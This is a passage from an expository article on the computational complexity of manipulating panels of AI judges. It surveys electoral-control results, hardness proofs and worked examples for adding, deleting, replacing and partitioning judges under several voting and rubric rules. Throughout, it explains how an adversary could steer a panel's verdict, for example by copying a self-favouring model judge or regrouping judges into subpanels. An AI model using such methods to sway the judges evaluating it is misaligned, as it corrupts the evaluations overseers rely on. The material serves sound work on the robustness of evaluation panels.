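Copying a judge under the cap does not help, because the copy ranks the same three rivals above w again. The proof fails without the cap. Each pool judge ranks w above all but three of its 3k rivals, so an adversary who can add many judges may win without finding an exact cover.

In the proof for deleting judges, w starts tied with every rival. Each set has a judge who ranks the set's three rivals above w, and other judges balance these votes. Removing a set's judge puts w ahead of those three rivals, while removing a balancing judge never helps. To put w ahead of all 3k rivals with k deletions, the adversary again needs an exact cover. Copying is irrelevant here because the adversary adds no judges.

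A small cap doesn't necessarily make the search manageable when the pool is large. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) studies a procedure, used in many parliaments, in which the current winner faces the next option on a fixed list. An option placed first has to beat every other in turn, so it wins only if it is the Condorcet winner. For such an option, control by adding or deleting voters is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of voters added or deleted. This is the same kind of evidence of difficulty as the W[2]-hardness of fallback voting. Control by deleting voters is hard in the same sense even for an option placed last, which only has to beat the winner of the earlier rounds.

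### Unlimited copying leaves the problem hard

When the adversary can add as many copies as they like, the problem is easy under approval voting but stays NP-hard under head-to-head comparison. The proof worked out here again starts from exact cover by 3-sets, with 3k elements. It adds two rivals, y and z, which force the adversary to add exactly k judges even without a cap.

The options are w, y, z and one rival for each element. The panel has k + 1 judges:

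- k judges rank y first and w second, with the elements and z below.
- One judge ranks all the elements first, then w, then y and z.

So w leads each element by k − 1 votes and z by k + 1, and trails y by k − 1. The pool has one judge for each set, who ranks z and the elements outside the set above w, and y and the set's three elements below w. The adversary can add any number of copies of any pool judge.

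Suppose the adversary adds t judges, counting copies.

1. Every added judge prefers w to y, so w's margin over y becomes t − (k − 1). It is positive only if t is at least k.
2. Every added judge prefers z to w, so w's margin over z becomes (k + 1) − t. It is positive only if t is at most k.
3. The adversary must therefore add exactly k judges. If c of them rank a given element below w, the other k − c rank it above w. The margin over that element becomes (k − 1) + c − (k − c) = 2c − 1, which is positive only if c is at least 1.

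Every element must therefore belong to at least one of the k chosen sets. These sets have only 3k places in total, so each element appears exactly once, no set appears twice, and the chosen sets form an exact cover. Conversely, if an exact cover exists, adding its k judges makes w beat every rival by one vote. So a fast method for deciding whether w can win would also solve exact cover.

A panel's margins are all even if it has an even number of judges and all odd if it has an odd number. The construction also meets this condition, since k − 1 and k + 1 are always both even or both odd. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* describes McGarvey's method, which builds a panel for any set of margins that meets the condition. It uses pairs of judges who agree on one comparison and cancel each other out on the others.

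The six-judge pool from the approval example illustrates the proof. It has k = 3 and the sets A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6}, C = {6, 7, 8}, D = {1, 4, 7}, E = {2, 5, 8} and F = {3, 6, 9}. The table gives the votes for w and for its rival in each comparison.

| Rival | Before any addition | After adding D, E, F | After adding A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1–3 | 4–3 | 4–3 |
| z | 4–0 | 4–3 | 4–3 |
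| Element 6 | 3–1 | 4–3 | 5–2 |
| Element 9 | 3–1 | 4–3 | 3–4 |
| Each other element | 3–1 | 4–3 | 4–3 |

Adding D, E and F makes w the winner, but adding A, B and C leaves w losing to element 9. Under approval voting, an adversary who mistakenly added A, B and C could fix the mistake by adding a fourth judge. With head-to-head comparisons, adding any fourth judge ties z with w at 4 to 4.

The problem is also in NP, and so NP-complete, when the input lists judge types and the numbers are written in digits. It is an integer program, and any integer program with a solution has one short enough to check quickly. Since a successful plan in the construction never repeats a judge, the hardness proof also covers a fixed pool with no cap.

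An adversary who is willing to add more judges than necessary gains nothing in these instances, because every successful plan has exactly k judges. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that under approval voting, a fast method can always get within a logarithmic factor of the smallest number of added or deleted voters, and no fast method can do substantially better unless P equals NP. The paper classifies both adding and deleting voters as inapproximable under the Condorcet rule. Computational hardness is therefore a stronger obstacle under the Condorcet rule than under approval voting, at least in the worst case.

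### A judge who ranks the answer first

The proof depends on a pool in which every judge prefers z to w. An adversary with a judge who ranks w first has a much simpler task, because each copy of that judge adds a vote for w against every rival. The adversary needs one more copy than the largest lead, in votes, that any rival has over w. In the example, y leads w by two votes, so three copies are enough.

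A made-to-order judge can rank w first, and the order of the other answers doesn't matter. If the adversary can copy judges, one ordinary judge that ranks w first works just as well. The model that wrote w may be such a judge. Gao and colleagues confirmed that models tend to favour their own answers when ranking, and found that aggregating the six rankings greatly reduced the effect. But each model had one vote in their panel, and an adversary who could add copies of one model would remove that safeguard.

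An adversary who replaces judges instead of adding them must also choose whom to remove. Replacing a judge who ranked a rival above w can improve w's margin over that rival by two votes, while replacing one who already preferred w gains nothing in that comparison. The adversary therefore wants to remove judges who ranked w's strongest rivals above w.

Even when no judge ranks w first, adding a mixture of judges may have the same effect. Suppose one judge ranks only a above w, another only b and a third only d. Adding all three gives w two votes to one against each rival, a net gain of one vote. Adding the three judges ten times therefore overcomes any deficit of nine votes. Linear programming can find a mixture that gives w a net gain against every rival it has yet to beat and no net loss against the others, or show that none exists. This takes polynomial time because the mixture can be in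 fractions, which the adversary can then scale up to whole numbers of judges.

An adversary with no cap can therefore run this quick test before trying anything harder. The difficult cases are those where every helpful mixture reduces w's support against some rival that w currently beats, as with z in the proof.

### Few answers or orderly preferences

The proof also needs many answers. With three answers there are only six rankings, so there are six types of judge. If the goal is to make w win, these reduce to four, according to whether a judge ranks only rival a, only rival b, both or neither above w. For any fixed number of answers, Lenstra's method solves the resulting integer program in polynomial time, as it does under approval voting, however many copies of judges the adversary can add.

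The six answers in Gao and colleagues' panel can be ranked in 720 ways, but there are only 32 sets of rivals that a judge can place above w.

The search becomes easy if the judges' preferences are what election theorists call single-peaked. Suppose the answers differ mainly in length, and each judge has a favourite and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. Then w only has to beat the next shorter and the next longer answer to win. A judge who prefers w to the next shorter answer also prefers it to all shorter answers, and the same holds for longer answers. No judge ranks both neighbours above w, so the adversary only needs to count three kinds of judge.

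*Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2014) notes that control by adding or deleting voters under the Condorcet rule takes polynomial time when preferences are single-peaked. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* shows that, in this case, even counting all the successful sets of added or deleted voters takes polynomial time, while the same counting problem is #P-complete for unrestricted rankings. *The Shield that Never Was* (2009) proved that single-peaked preferences also make control by adding or deleting voters polynomial-time under approval voting, where it is NP-hard in general. The paper explains that hardness proofs need complicated collections of votes, which single-peaked preferences rule out.

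Another pattern, called single-crossing, may suit AI judges better. The judges can be ordered, perhaps from lenient to strict, so that for any two answers, support switches from one to the other at most once along the order. With an odd number of judges, the majority then agrees with the middle judge on every comparison. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports that some control problems under plurality and Condorcet are hard in general but easy when the rankings are single-crossing.

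Someone would have to measure how closely real judges follow either pattern. If the judges strongly preferred longer answers, or answers from one model family, their rankings would move closer to such an order. If each judge checked something different, such as the mathematics, the sources or the style, their rankings would be less likely to fit one.

### Searching every combination

Most current panels are small enough to search completely. A panel of nine judges, the size Kohli studied, has 2⁹ = 512 subsets. An adversary who can delete judges can quickly count the votes in each subset and keep the largest one that makes w win.

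Adding copies takes more computation, but not much more if the cap is low. With n judge types and at most k additions, there are C(n + k, k) combinations, including adding nobody. For 50 types and at most five additions, that is 3,478,761 combinations. An ordinary computer can go through them quickly because each one only requires checking w's margin against every rival.

The number of combinations grows fast with the cap. With the same 50 types, ten additions give about 75 billion combinations, and twenty give about 160 million billion. At that size an adversary would use integer programming software, which discards large groups of combinations without checking each one. Such software often solves problems of 50 variables quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to.

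An organiser can count the votes just as fast. Before publishing a close verdict, they could check every way of removing one or two judges and report whether the winner changes. They could do the same for additions if they know which judges could be added.

### The Borda count and the Schulze method

Because the pure Condorcet rule often has no winner, an organiser may prefer a rule that always produces one, such as the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across all its head-to-head comparisons, so large wins can make up for narrow losses. If three judges rank the answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, then a beats both rivals by 3 to 2, but b wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6.

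The Schulze method, which the Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation use, also takes account of indirect comparisons. If a beats b and b beats c, there is a path from a to c, and the path is as strong as its narrowest win. An answer wins if its strongest path to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest path back. A Condorcet winner always wins under this method.

The survey by Chen and colleagues lists known results for these rules in a table. Each result below holds both for adding and for deleting voters.

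| Rule | Making an answer win | Blocking an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy |
| Borda count | hard | easy |
| Condorcet | hard | easy |
| Schulze | hard | hard |

To block an answer under the Borda count, the adversary can again take one rival at a time, add the judges who place it furthest above the target, and check whether its score catches up. Made-to-order judges take a little more planning than under the Condorcet rule, because a judge who ranks w first still gives points to the rivals, and the adversary must decide which rivals can safely receive them.

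Under the Schulze method, a path can run through other answers, so the adversary cannot consider one rival alone. In an example from Chen and colleagues with twelve voters and four candidates, d beats b and c, b beats a and c, c beats a, and a beats d, each by two votes. Every path therefore has strength two, so all four candidates tie for the win.

Six added voters make d the only winner. They raise the margins of d over b, b over a and b over c to four, and leave the other three margins at two. The path from d through b to a now has strength four, while a's direct win over d has strength two. So d wins, although the voters still prefer a to d by 10 to 8. An adversary trying to stop d would have to consider all these margins, and adding votes that weaken one path may strengthen another.

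The last row of the table offers less protection when there are few answers, so it may be less useful than it looks to a safety panel whose organiser mainly fears that someone will block a particular verdict. In *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton call this resistance "quite fragile". Their method lists every pattern of paths that could decide the election, then uses an integer program to test whether some permitted change produces each one. The number of patterns may be very large, but it depends only on the number of candidates, so the running time is polynomial when the number of candidates is fixed. A panel choosing between pass, fail and unsure would therefore get little security from the Schulze method's complexity.

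### Worst cases and typical cases

Bartholdi and colleagues suggested that hardness might protect elections, but they could not tell how often hard instances arise. Rothe and Schend (2018), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, made the first attempt to find out by experiment for NP-hard control problems. They tested adding and deleting voters under Bucklin and fallback voting, where making a candidate win this way is hard, but did not test the Condorcet rule. Bucklin voting counts first places on the ballots, then adds second places, and so on until a candidate has a majority. Fallback voting does the same with ballots that rank only the candidates the voter approves of.

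They generated elections with 4 to 128 voters and 4 to 128 candidates, 500 for each combination of sizes. In half the tests, all rankings were equally likely. In the other half, about two thirds of voters followed one of two mainstream views. The adversary could add or delete voters, up to a third of the number in the election. The search tried the most promising voters first and stopped after ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer if it had not finished.

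The algorithm failed to finish in only 6% to 16% of the elections, depending on the rule, the type of change and the way of generating votes. In the rest, it either found a successful change or showed that none existed. Rothe and Schend concluded that NP-hard control problems "can often be solved effectively in practice". Control was almost always possible in the random elections for some of the problems with the most elaborate hardness proofs, which involve partitioning the voters. Rothe and Schend suggest that the structures in those proofs seldom arise by chance.

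The averages include many small elections that any search could finish. For deleting voters, searches began to time out above 32 voters, or at 16 voters when there were 128 candidates. These timeouts support the argument that computational difficulty shields large panels from manipulation more than the averages do. But the tests used a simple search with a ten-minute limit, so they reveal little about what a determined adversary could achieve with better software.

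Yang accepts that such experiments weaken the argument that computational complexity is a barrier to changing the verdict, but considers worst-case results a necessary foundation. Bui and colleagues also raise the objection that an adversary may settle for using a few more judges than the minimum. This objection is weaker under the Condorcet rule, where finding any successful plan can be hard.

The construction with y and z gives the adversary no spare additions, because all the pool judges must agree on two comparisons and w's starting margins must permit exactly k additions. Random pools rarely fit this pattern. If 50 judges ranked six answers at random, the chance that none of them ranked w first would be about 0.01%, and an adversary who could copy judges would need only one judge who ranked w first. With 16 answers, the chance would still be only about 4%.

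Real judges share many preferences, so these figures are too optimistic for an adversary backing a weak answer w, which perhaps no judge in the pool would rank first. If some rival already beats w and every judge in the pool prefers that rival to w, the adversary can see without a long search that adding judges won't help. Computation is the obstacle only when the pool's support for w is mixed, there are many answers, and the adversary cannot obtain a judge who ranks w first.

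## A rubric panel whose verdict follows from several criteria

So far, the judges have voted directly on the answers. Many panels instead use a rubric, a list of criteria such as "accurate" and "safe". The judges vote on each criterion, and those votes determine the verdict. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into tests, a criterion passes if more than half the judges accept it, so a tie fails. Each criterion has a weight, and the answer passes if the total weight of the criteria it meets is high enough. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), which uses one judge at a time, normally passes an answer only if it meets every criterion. The examples below decide each criterion by majority vote and pass an answer only if it meets all the criteria.

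Judgment aggregation, the theory of such panels, studies how to combine yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions. The premises are the questions that the judges decide directly, which here are the criteria. The conclusions, here the verdict, follow from the premises.

### Passing an answer that most judges would fail

Suppose three judges assess an answer as follows.

| | Accurate | Safe | Judge's own verdict |
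|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | pass |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | fail |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | fail |
| Majority | yes | yes | fail |

Each criterion gets two of the three votes, so the answer passes, although only Judge 1 would pass it. If the judges voted directly on the verdict, the answer would fail 2 to 1.

This conflict is known as the doctrinal paradox. Selker (2021), in *Voting and Judgment Aggregation*, traces it to work by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986 on courts with several judges. In a standard example, a court has to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant breached it. A majority answers yes to each question, but a majority finds that the defendant is not liable. The majority's answers contradict one another even though each judge's answers are consistent. The premise-based procedure avoids the contradiction by having judges vote only on the premises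 and deriving the conclusion from the results.

With three criteria, an answer can pass even if no judge would pass it. If each of three judges rejects a different criterion, every criterion still gets two votes.

The Kemeny procedure, a relative of the Kemeny–Young method for rankings, instead picks the consistent set of judgements that disagrees least with the judges. In the example, "accurate and safe", "accurate only" and "safe only" tie with four disagreements each, counting those on the verdict. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) considers an adversary who adds or deletes questions under this procedure. On a rubric panel, that would mean changing the criteria rather than the judges.

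### Adding, deleting and replacing judges

Adding a copy of Judge 2 makes the answer fail. "Accurate" now passes by 3 to 1, but "safe" is tied at 2 to 2.

*DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models respond to people in crisis, had accidental copies of this kind. It takes a majority of three judges on each criterion, but in 48 of 161,550 records a judge returned the whole rubric twice. Counting both copies would have given that judge two votes out of four, which amounts to a veto if ties fail, since the other two judges can do no better than a tie. The researchers therefore reduced the copies to one vote per criterion. The copies differed on 47 of the 347 criteria affected, and the researchers counted those as not met.

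Deleting any one of the three judges in the example also makes the answer fail, even if the deleted judge is Judge 2 or 3, who would have failed it themselves, because at least one criterion then ends in a 1–1 tie. Similarly, a panel of only Judges 1 and 2 fails the answer on safety, and adding Judge 3, who would also fail it, makes it pass. Under plurality, an adversary could sort judges into supporters and opponents, but on a rubric panel a judge's own verdict may not show whether having that judge on the panel helps the adversary.

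Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues (2012), in *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, defined control by adding, deleting and replacing judges for this setting and illustrated each with examples from law:

- Parties to an international arbitration can ask for several arbitrators instead of one, perhaps hoping to appoint someone sympathetic.
- Lawyers in an American jury trial can have potential jurors removed for bias, and can reject a limited number without giving a reason.
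- A party that successfully challenges an arbitrator's impartiality gets a substitute. Some parties use such challenges as "guerrilla tactics" to remove an arbitrator who is likely to rule against them.

All three procedures also have honest uses, as Baumeister and colleagues point out.

AI panels also have recusals. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultation, excludes a judge that comes from the same vendor as the model being judged. It uses the median score with three judges and the mean with two, so a recusal changes the rule as well as the panel. If the scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.8, but without the third judge the mean is 0.5. The researchers compared the two rules on 168,383 sets of three scores. In two parts of the rubric, using the mean instead of the median would have moved more than half of the results by over 0.05.

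### Uniform and constant quotas

Baumeister and colleagues studied two kinds of quota. Under a *uniform premise-based quota rule* with quota q, where 0 ≤ q < 1, a criterion passes if more than qn of the n judges accept it, so a quota of 1/2 requires a majority. Under a *constant premise-based quota rule*, a criterion passes if more than a fixed number of judges accept it, whatever the size of the panel. Baumeister and colleagues compare this to a referendum that needs a fixed number of yes votes regardless of turnout.

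With three judges, the uniform rule ("more than half") and the constant rule ("at least two") are the same. When a fourth judge joins, the uniform rule requires three votes and the constant rule still requires two, so adding a copy of Judge 2 makes the answer fail only under the uniform rule. Under a constant quota, adding judges can never make a passing criterion fail, and deleting judges can never make a failing one pass. Replacing judges doesn't change their number, so the two kinds of rule are equivalent in that case.

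### Two definitions of success

An election has one winner, but a rubric panel produces a result for every criterion as well as a verdict. Let J be the set of results the adversary wants, which need not cover every criterion. F is the rule, T the panel, and S′ a selection of at most k judges from the pool. Baumeister and colleagues define two goals:

- The exact goal is to obtain everything in J, so that J ⊆ F(T ∪ S′).
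- The distance goal is to get closer to J than before, so that H(J, F(T ∪ S′)) < H(J, F(T)).

H is the Hamming distance, which here counts the results in J that the panel does not deliver. Suppose an answer fails on both accuracy and safety, and the adversary wants it to pass on both. The distance is three, because accuracy, safety and the verdict all differ from J. If the adversary gets accuracy to pass, the distance falls to two, which meets the distance goal even though the answer still fails. If the adversary cares only about the verdict, J contains only the verdict and the two goals are the same.

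Baumeister and colleagues see no need for a separate definition of destructive control, because preventing a pass is the same as seeking a fail. Seeking a fail and seeking a pass can still differ greatly in difficulty. If every criterion must pass, an adversary who wants a fail needs only one criterion to fail, and can check each in turn by counting the available judges who reject it. An adversary who wants a pass has to find a single group of judges that passes every criterion.

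### What makes the problem hard

Endriss, Grandi and Porello began studying judgment aggregation as a computational problem in two conference papers in 2010. In a 2012 journal article, *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, they examined how hard it is to compute a panel's collective judgement and to work out whether a judge can gain by misreporting. For control, Baumeister and colleagues proved that both the exact and the distance problems are NP-complete in the following cases:

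- adding or deleting judges under the more-than-half rule;
- adding or deleting judges under any constant quota;
- replacing judges under any uniform quota.

Adding judges under the more-than-half rule is hard even when no conclusion is derived from the criteria and the adversary just wants a particular result on each one. It is hard because the adversary must accept all of an added judge's votes together. If the adversary could change votes on single criteria, they could count how many more votes each criterion needed and add up the counts. Baumeister and colleagues call changing votes in this way microbribery, and prove that the exact version takes polynomial time when the adversary specifies a result for every criterion.

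They also proved W[2]-hardness for two related problems. This means that manipulation by a single judge probably stays hard in large instances even when the judge misreports only a few criteria, and that exact bribery probably stays hard even when the adversary can bribe only a few judges.

The bribery result also applies to replacing judges with new ones whose votes the adversary chooses. Even if the adversary knows exactly how the new judges should vote, they still have to choose which judges to remove, and that choice alone can be hard to compute when the rubric is long.

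Baumeister and colleagues do not state W[2]-hardness for control itself, and in a 2020 article with Selker, reprinted in her thesis, they leave such questions to future research. But several of the article's proofs start from the dominating set problem, which is to decide whether one can choose at most k points in a network so that every other point is linked to a chosen one. This problem is W[2]-complete when k is the parameter. Because the proofs use the same k as the adversary's cap, they establish W[2]-hardness for adding and deleting judges under constant quotas, and for replacing judges under both kinds of quota.

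### From exact cover to a rubric

The proof for adding judges under the more-than-half rule uses exact cover by 3-sets, as the proofs for approval voting and head-to-head comparison did. Given 3k elements and a list of sets of three, Baumeister and colleagues construct a panel as follows:

1. The rubric has one criterion for each element, plus an extra one, criterion 0.
2. The panel has k + 1 judges. One accepts every criterion, k − 1 accept all except criterion 0, and one rejects everything.
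3. The pool has one judge for each set, who accepts criterion 0 and the three criteria in the set and rejects the rest.
4. The adversary can add at most k judges and wants every criterion to pass.

At the start, each element's criterion has k votes out of k + 1 and passes (if k is at least 2), while criterion 0 has one vote and fails. If the adversary adds t judges, criterion 0 has t + 1 votes out of k + 1 + t. This is more than half only if t is at least k, so the adversary has to add exactly k judges.

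The panel then has 2k + 1 judges, and a criterion needs k + 1 votes. Each element's criterion already has k votes and needs at least one more. The added judges supply 3k votes for these 3k criteria, so each criterion must get exactly one. The added judges' sets therefore form an exact cover. Conversely, adding the judges from any exact cover makes every criterion pass.

The proof also covers the distance goal. At the start, the panel's outcome differs from what the adversary wants only on criterion 0, so the only possible improvement is a complete match.

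With the pool of six judges from the approval example, k is 3 and the panel starts with four judges. Adding D, E and F gives every criterion four votes out of seven, but adding A, B and C leaves criterion 9 with three, so it fails.

### Whether copying helps

The proof still holds if the adversary can copy pool judges but add at most k judges in total, because a second copy of a judge would accept the same three criteria again and leave other criteria one vote short.

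The problem also stays hard without a cap on the number of added judges, provided k is at least 3. Suppose the adversary adds k + d judges, with d at least 1, giving a panel of 2k + 1 + d members. Each element's criterion already has k votes, so it needs at least 1 + d/2 more to reach a majority. Across all 3k criteria, that makes at least 3k + 3kd/2 votes. But each added judge approves only three of these criteria and rejects the rest, so the added judges supply 3k + 3d votes in total, which is too few whenever k is more than 2. Adding more than k judges therefore cannot give every element's criterion a majority.

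The pattern is the same as in head-to-head comparison, and for an all-must-pass rubric the two problems are identical. "The criterion passes" replaces "w beats this rival", and a judge can reject any set of criteria just as a judge can rank any set of rivals above w. The adversary's shortcuts therefore also work here. Adding judges is no longer hard if the adversary can copy, or make to order, a judge who accepts every criterion. If the weakest criterion has a votes out of n and does not yet pass, the adversary needs n − 2a + 1 such judges.

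Under a constant quota, such as "a criterion passes once five judges accept it", an extra judge never counts against a criterion. An adversary with no cap on added judges can therefore add enough copies of everyone in the pool and see whether the answer passes, which makes constant quotas a poor choice for a panel that anyone can join. A cap makes the problem hard again when every criterion must pass. If each of 3k criteria is one vote short and each pool judge accepts three of them, k added judges are enough only if they form an exact cover, with each criterion accepted by exactly one of them.

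The proof from dominating set for replacing judges under a cap also holds when judges can be copied, because a second copy covers no new points.

### When the adversary's preferences are only partly known

The distance goal gives every criterion equal weight, but an adversary might care far more about safety than about accuracy. The article reprinted by Selker therefore covers adversaries whose preferences are only partly known, using categories that Dietrich and List introduced in 2007. It examines whether there is a change to the panel that the adversary might prefer, given what is known, and whether there is one they would certainly prefer.

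The table gives the answers for adding or deleting judges under the more-than-half rule, when the desired outcome specifies every result.

| What is known about the adversary | A change they might prefer | A change they would certainly prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how they rank outcomes | easy to find | impossible |
| The desired outcome is their favourite | easy to find | hard to find |
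| Gaining a desired result without losing another never makes things worse | hard to find | hard to find |
| They want as few mismatches as possible | hard to find | hard to find |

The two "easy" entries are easy because little is known about the adversary's preferences beyond its favourite outcome. If the panel has not reached that outcome, almost any other might be an improvement, so the adversary only needs to find a change that alters the result on at least one criterion. Both entries become hard when the adversary specifies only some of the results.

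The "impossible" entry means that an observer who knows nothing about the adversary's preferences can never be sure that a change to the panel benefits the adversary. This formally counts as immunity, but it does not protect a panel, because the adversary presumably knows what they want and can still change the panel.

### Short rubrics

All these hardness results apply only when the number of criteria can grow. With p criteria, a judge can fill in the rubric in at most 2ᵖ ways, so there are at most 2ᵖ judge types. Two criteria allow up to four types, five allow up to 32 and ten allow up to 1,024. If the criteria are logically connected, there are fewer types, because a consistent judge cannot give every combination of answers.

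If the number of criteria, p, is fixed, the adversary can list every combination of results that produces the desired verdict. For each combination, an integer program can check whether some permitted change achieves it. Adding judges takes one variable for each type, and deleting or replacing them takes at most another 2ᵖ variables for the judges removed. Lenstra's method therefore solves each program in polynomial time, even with unlimited copies. A weighted threshold like that of *AsymmetryZero* can lengthen the list, but never beyond 2ᵖ combinations.

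With two criteria, the adversary can work out by hand which judges to add. Suppose a panel of nine finds an answer accurate by 6 to 3 but unsafe by 5 to 4. If the adversary adds two judges who consider it safe but inaccurate, the answer passes both votes by 6 to 5. Adding only one would tie the safety vote, and adding three would tie the accuracy vote. The adversary never needs to add both a judge who votes yes only on the first criterion and a judge who votes yes only on the second, because together they leave both margins unchanged.

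An adversary can also try every combination of added judges when the rubric is short. With at most ten added judges, there are 1,001 combinations of judge types for two criteria, 43,758 for three and about 1.5 billion for five. Longer rubrics allow many more, but a small pool contains few of the possible types, so there are fewer combinations to try. The search becomes seriously difficult only when the rubric is long and the pool is large.

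If an adversary can choose how an added judge votes, a complicated formula for the verdict can make even a three-judge panel hard to analyse. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Judgment Aggregation for Premise-Based Quota Rules* that it is NP-complete to decide whether one judge out of three can obtain a desired conclusion by choosing how to vote. In their construction, the other two judges disagree on almost every criterion, so the third decides nearly all the results. The formula can then encode a logical puzzle with as many unknowns as there are criteria. An all-must-pass rubric or a score with positive weights avoids this difficulty, because an adversary who wants a pass can tell the new judge to accept every criterion.

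## A panel divided into subpanels

An adversary who cannot add, remove or replace judges may still be able to change the verdict by dividing the panel. In control by partition, the adversary splits the judges into two subpanels of any size. Each subpanel votes on all the options and nominates its winner, and the full panel then chooses between the nominees. The same judges decide throughout, whereas an appeal on GenLayer, an open network of AI validators, goes to a larger panel.

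A subpanel may end in a tie. Under the *ties-eliminate* rule it nominates no option, and under the *ties-promote* rule it nominates every tied option. When Bartholdi and colleagues showed that plurality is easy to control by partition, they required the adversary to find a split without ties. Hemaspaandra and colleagues introduced the two tie rules, which are now standard. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 standard types of control, 24 of which involve partition.

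### Winning with one first place out of five

Hemaspaandra and colleagues give an example of plurality voting with five voters. With judges as the voters, two rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, a, c, and one ranks them c, a, b. An adversary who wants c to win puts c's only supporter in a subpanel alone, and that subpanel nominates c. The other four judges split 2–2 between a and b, so if tied options are eliminated, their subpanel nominates nothing. Option c then wins the final unopposed, although four of the five judges rank it last.

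If tied options all advance, the same split sends a, b and c to the final, where c gets one vote. No other split makes c win, because a or b always reaches the final and the full panel prefers either of them to c by 4 to 1.

Splitting the panel can also leave it without a winner. Without one of b's supporters, a leads with two votes to one each for b and c. The adversary pairs one supporter of a with the supporter of b, and the other with the supporter of c. Both pairs tie, so none of the three reaches the final and the panel needs a fallback.

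With three options and ties eliminated, the adversary can make c win whenever c has at least one vote and both rivals have less than half the votes. Let x be the stronger rival and y the weaker one. The adversary puts all of y's supporters in one subpanel with an equal number of x's, so that x and y tie. The rest of x's supporters join all of c's in the other subpanel. There, c wins if s(x) − s(y) < s(c), which is true exactly when x has less than half of all the votes.

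An option with more than half the votes wins under either tie rule, however the judges are divided. It must have a majority in at least one subpanel, so it reaches the final, where it again has a majority. In Kohli's nine-judge panel, 977 of the 1,000 items had a majority label. On the other 23, where the votes divided 4–3–2, 4–4–1 or 3–3–3, an adversary could have made any of the three labels win just by regrouping the judges. For 4–3–2, the label with two votes wins if its supporters are grouped with one supporter of the leader, while the other six judges tie 3–3.

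The effect is even stronger under veto voting, in which each judge names the worst option and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. Maushagen and Rothe, in *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections*, show that when there are at least three options and ties are eliminated, the adversary can make c win unless some rival has no vetoes. Suppose seven of ten judges veto c, and one judge vetoes each of a, b and d. The adversary puts those seven in one subpanel, where a, b and d tie with no vetoes, so it nominates nothing. The other three judges form the second subpanel and nominate c, which becomes the verdict.

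### Why the tie rule changes the difficulty

Under plurality, the adversary can find a successful split in polynomial time if ties eliminate, but the problem is NP-complete if ties promote. This holds both for making an option win and for blocking one.

When ties eliminate, each subpanel nominates at most one option, so there are few possible finals to check. For each rival d, the adversary checks whether c could meet d in the final and beat it. It can if the full panel prefers c to d and every other option e satisfies s(e) ≤ s(c) + s(d) − 2, since e can get up to s(c) − 1 votes in c's subpanel and s(d) − 1 in d's and still lose both. If no rival qualifies, the adversary looks for two rivals that can eliminate each other in a tie. These tests use only vote totals and head-to-head results, so they remain fast even if the panel contains a million copies of a judge.

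When ties promote, any group of options might advance together, and the composition of the final affects how the first places divide. The hardness proof builds a panel from an instance of Hitting Set, with one option for each element, a leader c and a challenger w. Two kinds of judge create the difficulty:

- For each set, a block of judges ranks the set's elements first and c next. If none of those elements reaches the final, the whole block votes for c.
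- For each element, two judges rank that element first and w next. They vote for w only if the element stays out of the final.

To defeat c, the adversary therefore needs a final that includes at least one element of every set but no more than k elements in total. The remaining judges' votes make the totals so close that w cannot win otherwise. Choosing the elements is hard, but getting them into the final is simple. The adversary puts one supporter of each in the same subpanel as one supporter of w, so the elements and w tie with one vote each and all advance.

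This hardness does not protect small panels. Nine judges can be divided into two subpanels in only 256 ways, counting the split that leaves one empty, and a computer can try them all. Hemaspaandra and colleagues also give an eight-voter example that does not depend on ties. Three judges rank the options a, c, b, two rank them b, a, c, and three rank them c, a, b. The adversary puts the three judges who rank c first with two who rank a first, and puts the remaining judge who ranks a first with the two who rank b first. The first subpanel nominates c and the second nominates b. In the final, c beats b by 6 to 2, although a would have beaten c by 5 to 3.

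### Approval voting and head-to-head comparison

Hemaspaandra and colleagues combine their own results with those of Bartholdi and colleagues for three rules. In the head-to-head row, a subpanel without a Condorcet winner nominates nobody, so the tie rule makes no difference.

| Rule | Making an option win | Blocking an option |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, ties eliminate | easy | easy |
| Plurality, ties promote | hard | hard |
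| Approval, either tie rule | hard | easy |
| Head-to-head (Condorcet) | hard | easy |

The approval proofs again use exact cover by 3-sets. That problem allows at most k sets, but partition doesn't limit how many judges the adversary can move, so the proof has to create a limit. When ties promote, w can beat only one option, x, in the final, so the second subpanel must nominate x alone. To put w ahead in the first subpanel, the adversary has to move judges who represent sets into the second. These judges all approve an extra option, y, and x has only k + 1 approvals, so moving more than k of them would let y tie or beat x.

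Blocking c is easier because the adversary needs only two rivals, one to keep c from winning in each subpanel, and can test every pair. For example, suppose the panel uses head-to-head comparison and its seven judges prefer c to a and c to b, each by 4 to 3. Their rankings are cab (twice), cba, bac, bca, abc and acb. The adversary puts one cab judge and the acb judge in one subpanel, where a and c tie and neither wins. In the other subpanel of five, b beats both a and c by 3 to 2, so only b reaches the final.

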